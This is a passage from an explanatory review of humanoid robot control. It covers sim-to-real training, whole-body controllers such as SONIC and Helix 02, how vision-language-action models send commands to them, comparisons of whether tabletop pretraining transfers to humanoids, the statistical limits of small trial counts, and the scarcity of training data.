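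In their largest run, Luo and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots on each of 128 graphics processors, over half a million at once, and trained more often on the movements the robots failed at. A second network, the critic, estimates how well each attempt is going, using exact information from the simulator that a real robot can't measure, such as the true position of every body part. The policy gets only noisy versions of what a real robot's sensors provide, so engineers can discard the critic after training and run the policy alone.

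### From simulation to the real robot

No simulator matches a real robot exactly. Floors vary in grip, cables and batteries shift the robot's weight, and signals take time to reach the motors. Engineers therefore randomly vary friction, weight distribution and signal delay during training, a method called domain randomisation. A robot whose policy relies on one exact value of friction will fall in many of the simulations, so training favours movements that work across the whole range. The policy can also adjust to some extent, because its inputs include recent readings (the last ten time steps in SONIC, or about a fifth of a second), which show, for example, when a foot has slipped.

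| Quantity | Chen and colleagues | *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Mass | From 1 kg less to 2 kg more at the pelvis and torso | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal | Not listed |
| Delay | 0 to 2 control steps | 20 to 40 milliseconds | Not listed |
| Pushes | Random pushes, applied periodically | 0.5 m/s every 10 seconds | Up to 0.5 m/s horizontally |

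The friction and push rows use static friction where a team lists several kinds, and give pushes as sudden changes in the robot's speed.

A knee that swings at 5 radians a second moves 0.1 to 0.2 radians during a delay of 20 to 40 milliseconds. A policy trained without delay would keep correcting for a position that the knee has already left. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) reports that simulated delay was essential to stop the real robot from jittering. Random delays made training difficult, so half of the simulated worlds used a fixed delay of one step. SONIC transferred well even though its published list does not include delay, possibly because it runs on the robot's own computer and takes one or two milliseconds per decision.

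More randomisation isn't always better, since a policy that must cope with every possible floor may move too cautiously on an ordinary one. ASAP, one of the systems in *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills*, corrects the simulator instead. Researchers record how the real robot's motion differs from the simulated motion, learn a small adjustment to the commands that makes the simulator reproduce the difference, and then continue training the policy with that adjustment in place. This takes time on a real robot, which simulation is meant to save, but it helps with agile movements that leave little room for error.

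### SONIC

Luo and colleagues used this recipe to test whether a humanoid controller improves with scale, as language models do. They trained networks with 1.2 million, 16 million and 42 million parameters on up to 100 million frames of motion. The largest run took about 21,000 processor-hours, or a week on 128 processors. Even the largest network is far smaller than a language model, because it has to run 50 times a second on a computer inside the robot.

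They then tested it on 7,016 clips from 182 kinds of movement that were absent from the training data. In simulation, the biggest controller followed 99.6% of them and the smallest 98.0%, which are failure rates of one clip in 250 and one in 50. The success rate on the same clips was 98.5% in a different simulator, so even switching simulators caused some additional failures.

On a real Unitree G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. The upper body was almost as accurate as in simulation (an average error of 22.2 millimetres, against 21.8), but the error at the feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7 millimetres. A larger gap at the feet makes sense because they touch the real floor. An error of five centimetres hardly matters in a dance, but it can make the robot miss a step on a staircase.

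Success here means only that the robot's height and the heights of its hands and feet stayed within 25 centimetres of the recording. This criterion does not measure whether the robot could do anything useful. The motions it failed to track included crawling like a zombie and sitting cross-legged, which both involve long or complicated contact with the ground.

Luo and colleagues also compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller built specifically to walk at a commanded speed. Across speeds up to 5 metres a second, SONIC stayed up in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. This overstates SONIC's advantage at the speeds most jobs need, because OpenHomie mostly failed above 2 metres a second. In a separate test at or below that speed, its best version stayed up in 95% of runs. The comparison still supports the case for tracking varied motion, since SONIC's training was not limited to walking and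 OpenHomie stopped improving with more than eight processors.

### Why Agility samples hand positions evenly

People keep their hands in front of the body most of the time, so motion capture recordings contain few movements near the edges of a robot's reach. A controller that learns from them gets little practice at physical work such as reaching to the back of a high shelf. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a different approach for the company's humanoid, Digit. The training program picks hand positions and orientations at random, evenly across the robot's whole reach. It moves the hand targets between these positions at random speeds, does the same for the torso, and rewards the robot for following the targets.

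The resulting network has under a million parameters and trained for three or four days, which covered decades of simulated time. It also determines when the robot takes a step. Many humanoid systems rely on the feet staying planted while the hands work, which simplifies the mathematics but limits the robot's reach and its ability to respond to a shove.

Agility also gives its robots target positions in the room, whereas most legged robots follow a commanded speed. A robot told only to "walk forward at 0.3 metres a second" gradually drifts, and someone or something has to correct it. A robot with a target position can return there after a push, but it needs a way to measure its own position. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* had trouble keeping its humanoid in one spot, so it tracked the robot's head with motion-capture cameras, which a home or warehouse wouldn't have.

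Unlike training on human recordings, training on random hand targets doesn't teach a robot to kick, kneel or move naturally. Agility's evidence consists of demonstrations, including one of Digit shopping for groceries at an NVIDIA conference, so there is no success rate to compare with SONIC's. The argument about coverage is convincing even without that figure, and a team could combine random hand targets with targets from human recordings.

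### Uneven ground and falls

Training on a flat, empty floor gives a controller no practice with supports such as a chair that can hold the robot's weight. Policies trained in simulation still lose much of their stability under real loads and on irregular ground, according to the Beijing Daily journalist 赵 (2026) in *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型 推动人形机器人迈向真实作业*. The article covers Hi-WBC, a controller from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre that uses human motion as a rough plan and adapts the robot's footing and posture to the terrain.

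Most motion recordings don't capture the surroundings, so *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) infers the terrain from the movement. If a foot descends and stops abruptly 20 centimetres above the floor, there was probably a step under it. The software looks for such sudden stops, groups them into surfaces and builds matching steps, seats and platforms in the simulator. People checked 200 of the results and judged 92% correct. The method found about 73 hours of contact with terrain in nearly 2,200 hours of recordings.

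The controller has no camera. It infers the ground from about 3.7 seconds of joint and balance readings, and learns to predict both its own next state and which commands are likely to come next in its present situation. This second prediction acts as a filter on commands that don't fit. If the command z lies at a distance M from the centre μ of the nearest group of likely commands, measured in units of their spread, and M is greater than a limit R, the filter replaces z with

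$$z^{*} = \mu + \frac{R}{M}\,(z - \mu)$$

The team set R to 3, so a command at distance 6 moves halfway back to the centre. In one simulated test, the controller received a command for a spinning kick that would have knocked the robot over. With the filter, the robot turned without kicking.

On 150 clips with terrain, GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for HoloMotion-1, the best of three rivals, and 15.3% for SONIC. When the robot started on the ground, it got up and resumed the movement in 99.3% of trials with GigaBrain-WBC-0.5, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% with the rivals. On flat ground, GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 did slightly better than SONIC (96.3% against 94.1%). All these figures come from simulation.

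The comparison mainly shows that robots need to practise these situations. The rivals had little or no training on terrain or on getting up, and the test terrain came from the same software as the training terrain. When Cheng and colleagues removed the terrain from their own training, success dropped to 12.0%, below every rival. Removing both the predictions and the practice at getting up together cut recovery from falls to 9.6%, so we can't tell how much the predictions contributed.

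They also sent one operator's movements to two real robots at the same time. The one running SONIC half-squatted over a box without sitting on it, and in another trial dropped a box it was supposed to lift. The one running GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 sat down in the first trial and held on to the box in the second. These are individual demonstrations, but they are consistent with the simulated tests. The team acknowledges that the filter has an important limit. It detects whether a command is unfamiliar, which doesn't establish whether the movement is dangerous.

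A controller also has to fit a particular body. Cheng and colleagues moved theirs from the G1 to another humanoid, the Maker L01, but had to fine-tune it first. *X-WBC* (2026) describes one controller for several humanoids, which the team ran on four real robots of different sizes. The controller completed 729 of 800 simulated clips, just behind SONIC's 744. Sharing a controller between bodies seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for movements on flat ground.

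### How the slower model sends commands

A good controller can follow a movement but can't decide which movement to make. That is the job of the slower model, usually a VLA or a world action model. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a system as two policies joined by an intermediate command z. For a controller without a camera, their formula becomes

$$\pi(a, z \mid I, \ell, q) = \pi_{\text{high}}(z \mid I, \ell)\;\pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid q, z)$$

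where I stands for the images, ℓ for the instruction, q for the joint readings and a for the action. The slower model chooses z perhaps ten times a second, and the controller chooses a at least 50 times a second. Action chunking gives the controller something to follow between the slower model's decisions.

The form of z limits what the robot can do. If z can't express "put the right foot on the pedal", the slower model can't learn to command that movement, no matter how much data it is trained on.

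Some systems command the arms and legs separately, with detailed targets for the arms but only a speed and a height for the legs. Zheng and colleagues object to this arrangement. *HAF-VLA* uses 26 numbers for its commands: 14 for the arms, two for the hands, three for walking and turning, four for the waist and height, two for the head, and one that selects a skill. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar division in a system called HOMIE, where a person directs the reach and the lower-body controller moves as needed to keep the robot balanced.

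These commands have a plain physical meaning, so an engineer can read them. A bad walking command sends the robot to the wrong place but rarely tips it over. The arm commands also resemble those of a tabletop robot, which makes it easier to start from a model that has already learned to handle objects. However, the robot can use its legs only for standing and moving around.

**Compressed motion tokens.** In SONIC, an encoder network compresses the next moments of a whole-body movement into motion tokens, made up of 64 numbers that are each rounded to one of 32 levels. The controller's decoder turns these tokens and the robot's joint readings into joint targets. Luo and colleagues trained three encoders, one each for robot motion, human motion, and a mix of head and hand positions with leg movements, to produce similar tokens for the same movement. A person in a virtual-reality suit and a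 VLA can therefore use the same controller.

To test the tokens, they fine-tuned GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's own VLA, to output the 64 numbers plus 14 for the fingers. In the hardest task, the robot picked up a drink can, walked to a bin, stood on one leg to press the pedal with the other foot, and threw the can in. It succeeded in six of ten trials. When the same VLA output human body poses instead of tokens, it never succeeded. Over the three tasks they compared, the VLA succeeded 68% of the time with tokens and 27% with poses.

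Luo and colleagues credit the compactness of the tokens, but the two versions were about the same length (78 numbers against 81). A more likely explanation is that the decoder has learned to turn tokens into movements the robot can make, so a slightly wrong token still produces a reasonable movement, while a slightly wrong pose may be one the robot can't hold. Each task had only 10 to 20 trials, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

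Tokens are hard for people to interpret, and they tie the slower model to one controller, because retraining the controller may change what the tokens mean. In *WholeBodyWAM*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with a shared set of commands that have fixed physical meanings, such as pelvis height or torso angle, plus ten spare slots for whatever a particular controller needs. Their world action model succeeded in 91.9% of simulated trials with SONIC as the controller. When they fine-tuned it separately for SONIC and two other controllers, it averaged 89.2%, and its results varied less between controllers than those of the models they compared it with. The shared commands make the model less dependent on one controller, but it still needed fine-tuning for each.

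The shared commands include leg joint positions as well as walking speed, so they still control the feet. A model with the same starting point and the same extra training data, but without the shared commands, succeeded in 73.6% of the simulated trials. It also lacked a mechanism that brings in the rest of the body when an arm is poorly positioned for a movement, so the commands may explain only part of the improvement.

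**Direct output of every joint.** The slower model can also output a target angle for each joint. This is the least restrictive choice because the angles can describe any pose the robot can take, and engineers can check each number against the recording. *OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the one controlled comparison, tested three interfaces and found that the robot could do all the test tasks only with the one that covered every joint.

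However, the slower model then has to produce coordinated targets for the legs, where a small error can unbalance the robot, so most systems still use a whole-body controller to correct the targets. Output also takes longer if the model writes movements as text tokens, as RT-2 did. At one token per value, a single decision that plans 50 steps for 30 joints takes 1,500 tokens. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) speeds this up by generating all the tokens for one body part together, in a small, fixed number of steps, before moving on to the next part.

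SONIC can accept all three kinds of command, so these interfaces aren't strictly separate. For a task that needed no footwork, NVIDIA's team used a simpler one, made up of only the positions of the head and wrists, a height and a walking command. The robot moved an apple to a plate in 18 of 20 trials.

### Figure's Helix and Helix 02

Figure extended its model from controlling a robot's upper body to controlling the whole robot. The upper-body version, *Helix* (February 2025), has two parts. System 2 is a vision-language model that converts images of the scene and an instruction into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the goal. System 1 is a much smaller network that converts this vector and the latest images into movements of the wrists, fingers, torso and head, but not the legs.

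| Layer | Rate | Inputs | Outputs | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, System 2 (7 billion parameters) | 7–9 times a second | Camera images, wrist and finger positions, instruction | One vector that summarises the goal | Internet data, then about 500 hours of teleoperation |
| Helix, System 1 (80 million) | 200 times a second | The same images and positions, plus System 2's vector | 35 values for the wrists, fingers, torso and head | The same 500 hours, with the vision part first trained in simulation |
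| Helix 02, System 2 | Not stated | Images of the scene, instruction | A series of goal vectors | Not stated |
| Helix 02, System 1 | 200 times a second | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch, whole-body joint readings, System 2's vectors | A target for every joint | Not stated |
| Helix 02, System 0 (10 million) | 1,000 times a second | Joint readings, the motion of the robot's base, System 1's targets | Motor commands | Over 1,000 hours of human motion, in simulation |

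In the original Helix, System 1 computes between 22 and 29 actions for each new vector from System 2, so it can react when an object slips, even though its summary of the goal is a tenth of a second old or more. Figure trained the layers together, so they learned what the vector should contain without an engineer defining it. It also added a delay between the layers' inputs during training to match the delay on the real robot, for much the same reason that others simulate motor delays.

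The 500 hours of recordings had no written instructions at first, so Figure gave clips to another vision-language model and asked it what instruction would have led to the robot's actions. This makes labeling inexpensive, but the labels will be wrong wherever that model misinterprets the video.

Helix 02 keeps this arrangement and adds System 0 underneath. Figure trained System 0 much as Luo and colleagues trained SONIC, by having it track retargeted human motion in simulation with randomised physics. The training ran in more than 200,000 parallel environments. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It makes five adjustments for every target that System 1 sends, so the robot can correct its balance before the next target arrives.

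Helix 02 therefore uses two interfaces. System 2 sends System 1 a learned vector, which people can't easily read, and System 1 sends System 0 direct targets for every joint. Setting a target for every joint allows movements that separate arm and leg commands couldn't express. In the dishwasher demonstration, when the robot's hands are full, it pushes a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with its foot.

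Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system", which describes how the parts work together better than how the company built them. System 0 learned entirely in simulation, from human motion, and could in principle work with a different model. Because it is separate, the robot doesn't have to relearn balance for each new chore. In Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, published a little over a month later, the robot wipes a table, sidesteps between a sofa and a coffee table, and tucks a bin under one arm to free both hands. Figure says it added the new skills using only new data, without changing the algorithms.

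But it doesn't state how much data that took or how often the robot failed. The effort needed to teach the robot each additional chore depends on both, and a video of one successful run shows neither. Figure later released success rates for Helix 2.5 from trials in unfamiliar homes.

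## Experiments on whether tabletop learning carries over to whole-body tasks

Most recordings of robots at work come from arms mounted on tables or wheeled bases. If policies trained on these recordings adapt easily to humanoids, builders of whole-body robots can reuse about ten years of work. Otherwise, much of the data has to be recorded again on machines that are slower to operate and can fall over. OpenHLM (Hu et al., June 2026), the most systematic test so far, changed one part of a humanoid system at a time and kept the rest fixed.

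### OpenHLM

The robot was a Unitree G1 with simple grippers. Its tasks included moving a cup to a lower shelf, pulling a sword from its scabbard, and pressing a bin's pedal with one foot to drop a bottle in. Operators recorded 40 demonstrations of each task. The team ran every policy five times per task, using the same five starting layouts, and gave partial credit. For example, a robot that fetches the correct can but puts it down beside the mat gets two points out of three.

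They first compared three ways for an operator to steer the robot while recording, and trained one policy on each set of recordings.

| What the operator controls | Move a can | Move a cup to a lower shelf | Put a bottle in a pedal bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every joint | 86.7% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Arms and waist directly, legs only by speed and height | 66.7% | 93.3% | Impossible |
| Head and wrists, plus a walking command | 40.0% | Impossible | Impossible |

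Separate control of arms and legs, which treats a humanoid much like a wheeled robot, did best on the shelf task, scoring 14 points out of 15 against 12, but a single bad attempt could account for the difference. The result in the last column is more convincing because the operator had no way to command the foot. Control of every joint also produced calmer walking, with 12 steps per attempt on the can task compared with 42 for separate control.

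A comparison by Hu and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the value of tabletop data. They fine-tuned the same network on four humanoid tasks from three starting points. The robot averaged 91% progress when training started from Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had learned mostly from fixed and wheeled two-armed robots and never from a humanoid. It averaged 60% when training started from PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, and 42% when it started from random values.

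The PaliGemma version grasped less reliably and rarely recovered from a missed grasp. The version with no pretraining learned little beyond a rough walk. The team concludes that the ability to notice an error, correct it and retry carries over from arms to humanoids. This is plausible because SONIC handled balance, so the pretrained model could help without having learned to control legs. However, π0.5's pretraining also included web data and language tasks, and the PaliGemma version had to learn the movement-producing part of the network from scratch. The 31-point gap reflects all of these differences, so the share due to arm recordings is unknown.

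Adding the new joints to the model was easy. π0.5 handles up to 32 numbers per action and the G1 needed 34, so the team kept the numbers for the arms and grippers in their original places and added those for the legs, waist and trunk at the end. Putting the legs first, or resetting the layers that connect the network to these numbers, lowered the scores only slightly. The π0.5 and PaliGemma versions had nearly identical error on held-out demonstrations, and only trials on the real robot showed how much the pretraining helped.

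Hu and colleagues also tried something close to tabletop learning on the humanoid. For four tasks missing from the whole-body recordings, operators recorded only the handling, with the robot standing in one spot. Adding these recordings raised average progress on the four tasks from 33% to 87%, close to the 94% that whole-body recordings gave. The robot had learned from eight other tasks how to approach and leave a table, and it combined this with the new handling skills. Forty standing demonstrations took 13 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for forty whole-body ones.

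A person using hand-held grippers recorded forty demonstrations in only seven minutes. These worked about as well as teleoperated demonstrations on the three tasks that reused familiar movements, but they didn't teach the robot to pour, which required a new movement. The cameras and grippers used in the human demonstrations differed from the robot's, and the converted human movements didn't quite match teleoperated ones.

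In the final test, the robot picked one named fruit from a table 40 centimetres high, a second from a table at 70 centimetres, and put both on a shelf at 95 centimetres. OpenHLM competed against NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Ψ0, a humanoid VLA that learned from video of people and then from humanoid demonstrations. Both competitors' pretraining had included recordings of the G1. Over ten attempts each, OpenHLM scored 87.5%, GR00T 57.5% and Ψ0 48.8%. Recording the demonstrations took 1.14 hours for OpenHLM and 2.70 hours for the competitors.

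All three models had 120 demonstrations. OpenHLM's took less time because a person recorded 84 of them with hand-held grippers. When every demonstration was recorded on the robot (2.73 hours), OpenHLM scored 97.5%. The competitors also learned from recordings with separate control of arms and legs, and the team adapted Ψ0 to these recordings instead of making new ones for its usual controller. The result therefore supports the recipe as a whole, but it is weak evidence that an arm model is a better starting point than a model with humanoid experience.

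### MotionWAM and the conflicting results for π0.5

Zheng and colleagues borrowed little from arm policies except a design in which one network predicts video and another produces movements. They built MotionWAM from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video-prediction model with two billion parameters. The video network makes a single prediction pass without fully generating the coming frames, and the movement network uses its internal state. MotionWAM can therefore plan 4.9 stretches of movement a second, compared with 0.7 for a similar-sized model that generates the future video in full.

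Training added about 2,136 hours of first-person human and humanoid video, then G1 recordings from other laboratories, then the team's own demonstrations. On five of the tasks, the success rate was 70% with all three stages, 59% without the video, and 42% without the other laboratories' G1 recordings. Data from the same robot helped more than the video, which suggests that knowing how scenes change doesn't replace experience with a particular body.

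Across all nine tasks, MotionWAM succeeded in 76.1% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 43.9%. π0.5 succeeded in under 20%, although the team fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations. This result is hard to reconcile with OpenHLM, where π0.5 was the best starting point by a wide margin.

Other teams have tried π0.5 on humanoids. *Z-sight* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on a real G1. *Predicting Body-Part Engagement for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on SIMPLE, a set of simulated tasks for the same robot. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* reports two more results on SIMPLE.

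| Source | Tasks | Set-up for π0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 4 on a real G1 | Commands every joint, head and wrist cameras | 91% (partial credit) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 9 on a real G1 | Commands motion tokens, head camera only | Under 20% |
| Ye and colleagues | 6 on a real G1 | Commands motion tokens and finger joints, head camera only | 27% |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 in SIMPLE | One policy per task | 53% |
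| *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* | 6 in SIMPLE | One policy per task | 51% |
| *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* | 6 in SIMPLE | One policy for all tasks, only the movement part fine-tuned | 16% |

Partial credit explains some of the spread in scores, and the tasks differ. But in both set-ups with low scores on real robots, π0.5 also had to output SONIC's motion tokens. This may have hurt because recordings of arms contain nothing like these tokens, whereas a target angle for an elbow means much the same on a humanoid. The lack of wrist cameras, which show a grasp from close up, may also have hurt. However, resetting the connecting layers barely hurt performance in OpenHLM, so the tokens would explain the low scores only if they were much harder to relearn than joint angles. Running π0.5 with both kinds of command in one laboratory would help to settle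 this, but none of these teams did.

With enough demonstrations, a policy can apparently learn a single task without robot pretraining. ACT, the small policy that Zhao and colleagues developed for ALOHA, has no such pretraining. With a separate policy for each task, it succeeded in 149 of 180 SIMPLE attempts, compared with 92 for π0.5 and 154 for Ψ0. At the hardest level, where objects start in new positions, it still succeeded in 47 of 60. When one policy had to cover all the tasks, ACT succeeded in only 79 of 180.

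### WholeBodyWAM

Li and colleagues reused an arm model more directly, starting from DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion parameters already trained on two-armed manipulation. Their model, WholeBodyWAM, keeps DreamZero's outputs for the arms and fingers and adds a separate stream of commands for the rest of the body. One network produces both streams together with the predicted video, so the two streams can influence each other.

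The network also needs to know when the arms require help from the body. At each step, the software estimates how easily each arm can continue in its current direction (c), and compares that with the best value for any arm posture that puts the hand in the same place (c_ref). The result is

$$g = 1 - \frac{c}{c_{\text{ref}}}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the arm is well placed, g is near 0. If the arm is in an awkward posture, g approaches 1, and the planned arm movement gets more weight in the choice of body commands. The larger value of the two arms counts.

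In simulation, WholeBodyWAM succeeded in 91.9% of trials, while DreamZero with a resized output succeeded in 65.0%. Training DreamZero on the same 15,000 simulated humanoid demonstrations raised its success rate to 73.6%, which left most of the gap. WholeBodyWAM's success rate fell to 80.8% when the team merged its arm and body streams, and to 86.9% when they removed the mechanism based on g, which calculates when to use the body. Keeping the arm skills separate therefore seems to matter more than this calculation.

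In 20 trials of each of eight tasks on a real G1, WholeBodyWAM succeeded 81.3% of the time and DreamZero 57.5%. The two were almost level at clearing a table (90% against 85%), which relies almost entirely on the arms. At moving a box from place to place, WholeBodyWAM succeeded in 75% of trials and DreamZero in 35%. This suggests that arm skills carried over to a humanoid fairly well, but coordination with the rest of the body did not.

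The size of the real-world gap is less certain, because this version of DreamZero had not trained on the 15,000 extra demonstrations. In simulation, those demonstrations accounted for about nine points of the 27-point gap between the two models. Li and colleagues also didn't train their design without DreamZero's arm experience, so the value of that experience is unclear. Cosmos-3, a more general model from NVIDIA, reached 86.4% in simulation with only its output resized.

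When the instructions and the arrangement of objects were new, WholeBodyWAM dropped to 68.8% and DreamZero to 40.0%. In one trial, the team moved a towel 10 centimetres out of reach. The robot missed it, took a short step forward, turned its torso and picked it up, a sequence that was not in the demonstrations.

### From small arms to large ones

Transferring a skill from one arm to another is easier than transferring it to a whole-body task, and has progressed further. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7, its 2026 successor to π0.5, folded clothes on large industrial arms after learning the task only on smaller ones. This goes beyond the transfer between arms that O'Neill and colleagues measured in 2023, because cloth changes shape and larger arms need different joint movements to place a gripper in the same spot. But both robots have fixed bases, so the result is not evidence about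 balance, walking or choosing where to stand.

### Why tabletop and humanoid scores can't be compared

Ye and colleagues published Z-sight in November 2026, with results for single arms, pairs of arms and a humanoid. It resembles a world action model but predicts the compressed features that its vision system would extract from the next images, which takes less computing than predicting video. Its robot pretraining consisted of about 2,720 hours of data from two-armed robots and only 32 hours from humanoids. The team then fine-tuned it separately for each benchmark.

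| Test | Robot | Z-sight's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 40 tasks | One simulated arm | 97.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 50 tasks, tidy scenes | Two simulated arms | 82.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, same tasks, randomised scenes | Two simulated arms | 39.0% |
| SIMPLE, 12 tasks with human demonstrations | Simulated humanoid | 81.9% |
| SIMPLE, 5 tasks with computer-planned demonstrations | Simulated humanoid | 52.0% |
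| Six household tasks | Real Unitree G1 | 73.3% |

Success rates fall from LIBERO to SIMPLE, and on some humanoid tasks the drop is very large. Z-sight succeeded 53.3% of the time at putting an object in a container and hugging the container, and 30.0% of the time at bending to place something on a sofa. The drop can't be attributed to the robot's body alone, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, demonstrations, changes of scene and definitions of success. Nobody has established that a percentage point on one is equivalent to a percentage point on the other.

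The other rows show how much these differences matter. Randomising the scenes in RoboTwin lowered Z-sight's score by 43 points with the same arms and tasks, while the gap between LIBERO and the 12 SIMPLE tasks was 16 points. The source of the demonstrations matters too. In SIMPLE, Z-sight passed an object from hand to hand in 94.4% of attempts after learning from human demonstrations. It succeeded in 33.3% of attempts at a tabletop handover, which needs no walking, after learning from computer-planned demonstrations.

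LIBERO is also too easy to separate current models. All eight models in Ye and colleagues' comparison scored between 94.1% and 97.7%, which leaves little room for a model that is much better at tabletop work to score higher.

SIMPLE scores differ between teams even for the same model. Ψ0 scored 65.8% in Ye and colleagues' tests, 69.3% in Chen and colleagues' and 82.2% in Li and colleagues', because the teams chose different tasks and fine-tuned it differently.

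A fairer comparison uses one robot for both kinds of task, as Ye and colleagues did with their real G1. Two of the six tasks were short. In one, the robot put a toy dog in a box, and in the other it picked up a packet of snacks and turned to place it in a drawer. The other four involved walking and took two to five times as long to demonstrate as the dog task. π0.5 succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts at the short tasks and 4 of 40 at the walking tasks, while Z-sight succeeded in 15 of 20 and 29 of 40. The π0.5 results fit the view that tabletop learning stops helping once a robot has to walk. Z-sight is a counterexample, because its success rate was barely lower on the walking tasks even though nearly all of its robot pretraining came from two-armed machines.

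It isn't clear what made the difference. Removing future prediction cut success at the toy dog task from nine in ten to four in ten, but success at SIMPLE's hardest level fell only from 73.1% to 68.3%.

### How much ten trials can establish

In Ye and colleagues' tests, Z-sight put a plate of fruit in a fridge and closed the door in 7 of 10 attempts. The true success rate could be far from 70%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least seven successes is

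$$P(X \ge 7) = \sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

A robot with a true success rate of about 35% would have a 2.5% chance of seven or more successes in ten attempts, and a robot with a true rate of 93% would have a 2.5% chance of seven or fewer. The usual 95% confidence interval for seven successes in ten therefore runs from 35% to 93%. With 14 successes in 20, it would run from 46% to 88%. Narrowing it to ten points either side takes about 80 attempts.

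Comparisons between policies are even less certain. If one policy succeeds 7 times in 10, another must succeed no more than once in 10 for the difference to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level (Fisher's exact test). The best competitor at the fridge task, a world action model called Fast-WAM, succeeded five times, so the results on that task alone aren't enough to rank the two policies.

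Pooling trials across tasks makes the comparisons more reliable. Z-sight led Fast-WAM by 20 points with 60 trials each, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 37. MotionWAM led GR00T N1.7 by 32 points with 180 trials each, with an interval of about 23 to 42, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. In OpenHLM's pretraining comparison, each average comes from 20 attempts. In the worst case, where every attempt scored either zero or full marks, the uncertainty would be about 25 points either way, which is less than the 31-point gap between π0.5 and PaliGemma. The slight drops from reordering the joints are well within the noise.

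These intervals cover only chance variation between attempts at the chosen tasks. A second training run on the same data could produce a better or worse policy, and repeated trials of one policy don't measure that difference. More trials on a G1 would also reveal little about heavier humanoids or ones with different hands, and all the real-robot results from OpenHLM, MotionWAM, WholeBodyWAM and Z-sight come from the G1. HAF-VLA started from π0.5 on Tian Gong humanoids and got reasonable scores, so π0.5's usefulness isn't confined to the G1.

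Each team also tested its own method on tasks it had chosen, and had more reason to tune that method than its competitors'. Ye and colleagues checked one advantage this may have given them. They had retrained Z-sight's vision and language parts but left GR00T N1.7's frozen, as NVIDIA recommends. When they retrained GR00T's too, its SIMPLE score rose from 72.3% to 73.9%, still eight points behind Z-sight's.

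In their real-robot trials, Chen and colleagues ran each model 20 times per task, alternating between models under the same lighting. The staff who reset the scene and judged success did not know which model was running. Chen and colleagues' own model had the highest success rate, at 69.4% against 55.0% for GR00T N1.7. Without its extra training signal, which teaches the network when each part of the body should move, the same design scored 53.1%, no better than its competitors.

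## Studies of what more data and computing power bring

The experiments so far used a few dozen to a few hundred demonstrations per task to fine-tune policies. Language models became general after developers trained them with vastly more text and computing power, and many robotics companies are betting that the same approach will work for robots. Several teams have tested part of this idea by training one policy on increasing amounts of data. Most of that data shows hands at work, and far less shows whole bodies.

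### Why data is usually named as the main shortage

Robots have far less training data than language models, which learned from trillions of words, as the Ars Technica article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out. Ordinary video doesn't make up the difference because it doesn't record exact hand positions. *EgoDex*, a dataset recorded with Apple Vision Pro headsets that track each finger, has only 829 hours of video.

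Other teams have accepted less precise data to get more of it. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate hand positions in existing first-person footage, which brought their total to 20,854 hours. The US start-up Generalist has people wear pincers on their hands while they do manual jobs, which has produced over half a million hours of data, according to the company's *GEN-1*.

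Whole-body data is much scarcer. *λ0* (2026), from Alibaba and its mapping company Amap, introduces 500 hours of first-person video from people who also wore body trackers. *HuGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines three existing collections of data from teleoperated Unitree G1 humanoids, totaling 418 hours.

| Kind of data | Hours | Source | How rough the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | About 110 million per trillion words | *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums* for "trillions of words" | Very rough: assumes someone reads the text aloud at 150 words a minute |
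| Hands, from wearable pincers | Over 500,000 | Generalist | The company's own count of private data |
| Hands, from first-person video | 20,854 | Zheng, Niu and colleagues | Good count, but software estimated most hand positions |
| Human whole-body movement with video | 500 | *λ0* | Good count, before the team removed unusable recordings |
| Teleoperated humanoids | 418 | Liu and colleagues | Good count of three collections; others exist |

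Jia's guesses of half a million hours for manipulation and a thousand for whole-body movement are close to these counts. But the hours aren't interchangeable, because teleoperation records exactly what the robot's joints did, while movements in human video must be converted to the robot's body. The table omits the motion recordings used to train controllers such as SONIC because they contain no camera images. Without images, they can teach a robot to balance but not to find objects.

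Whole-body tasks also seem to need more data. In *EgoHumanoid*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) needed roughly two to three times as many demonstrations for whole-body tasks as for fixed-base tasks of similar difficulty. A walking robot rarely stops in the same place twice, so it sees the object from a different angle each time.

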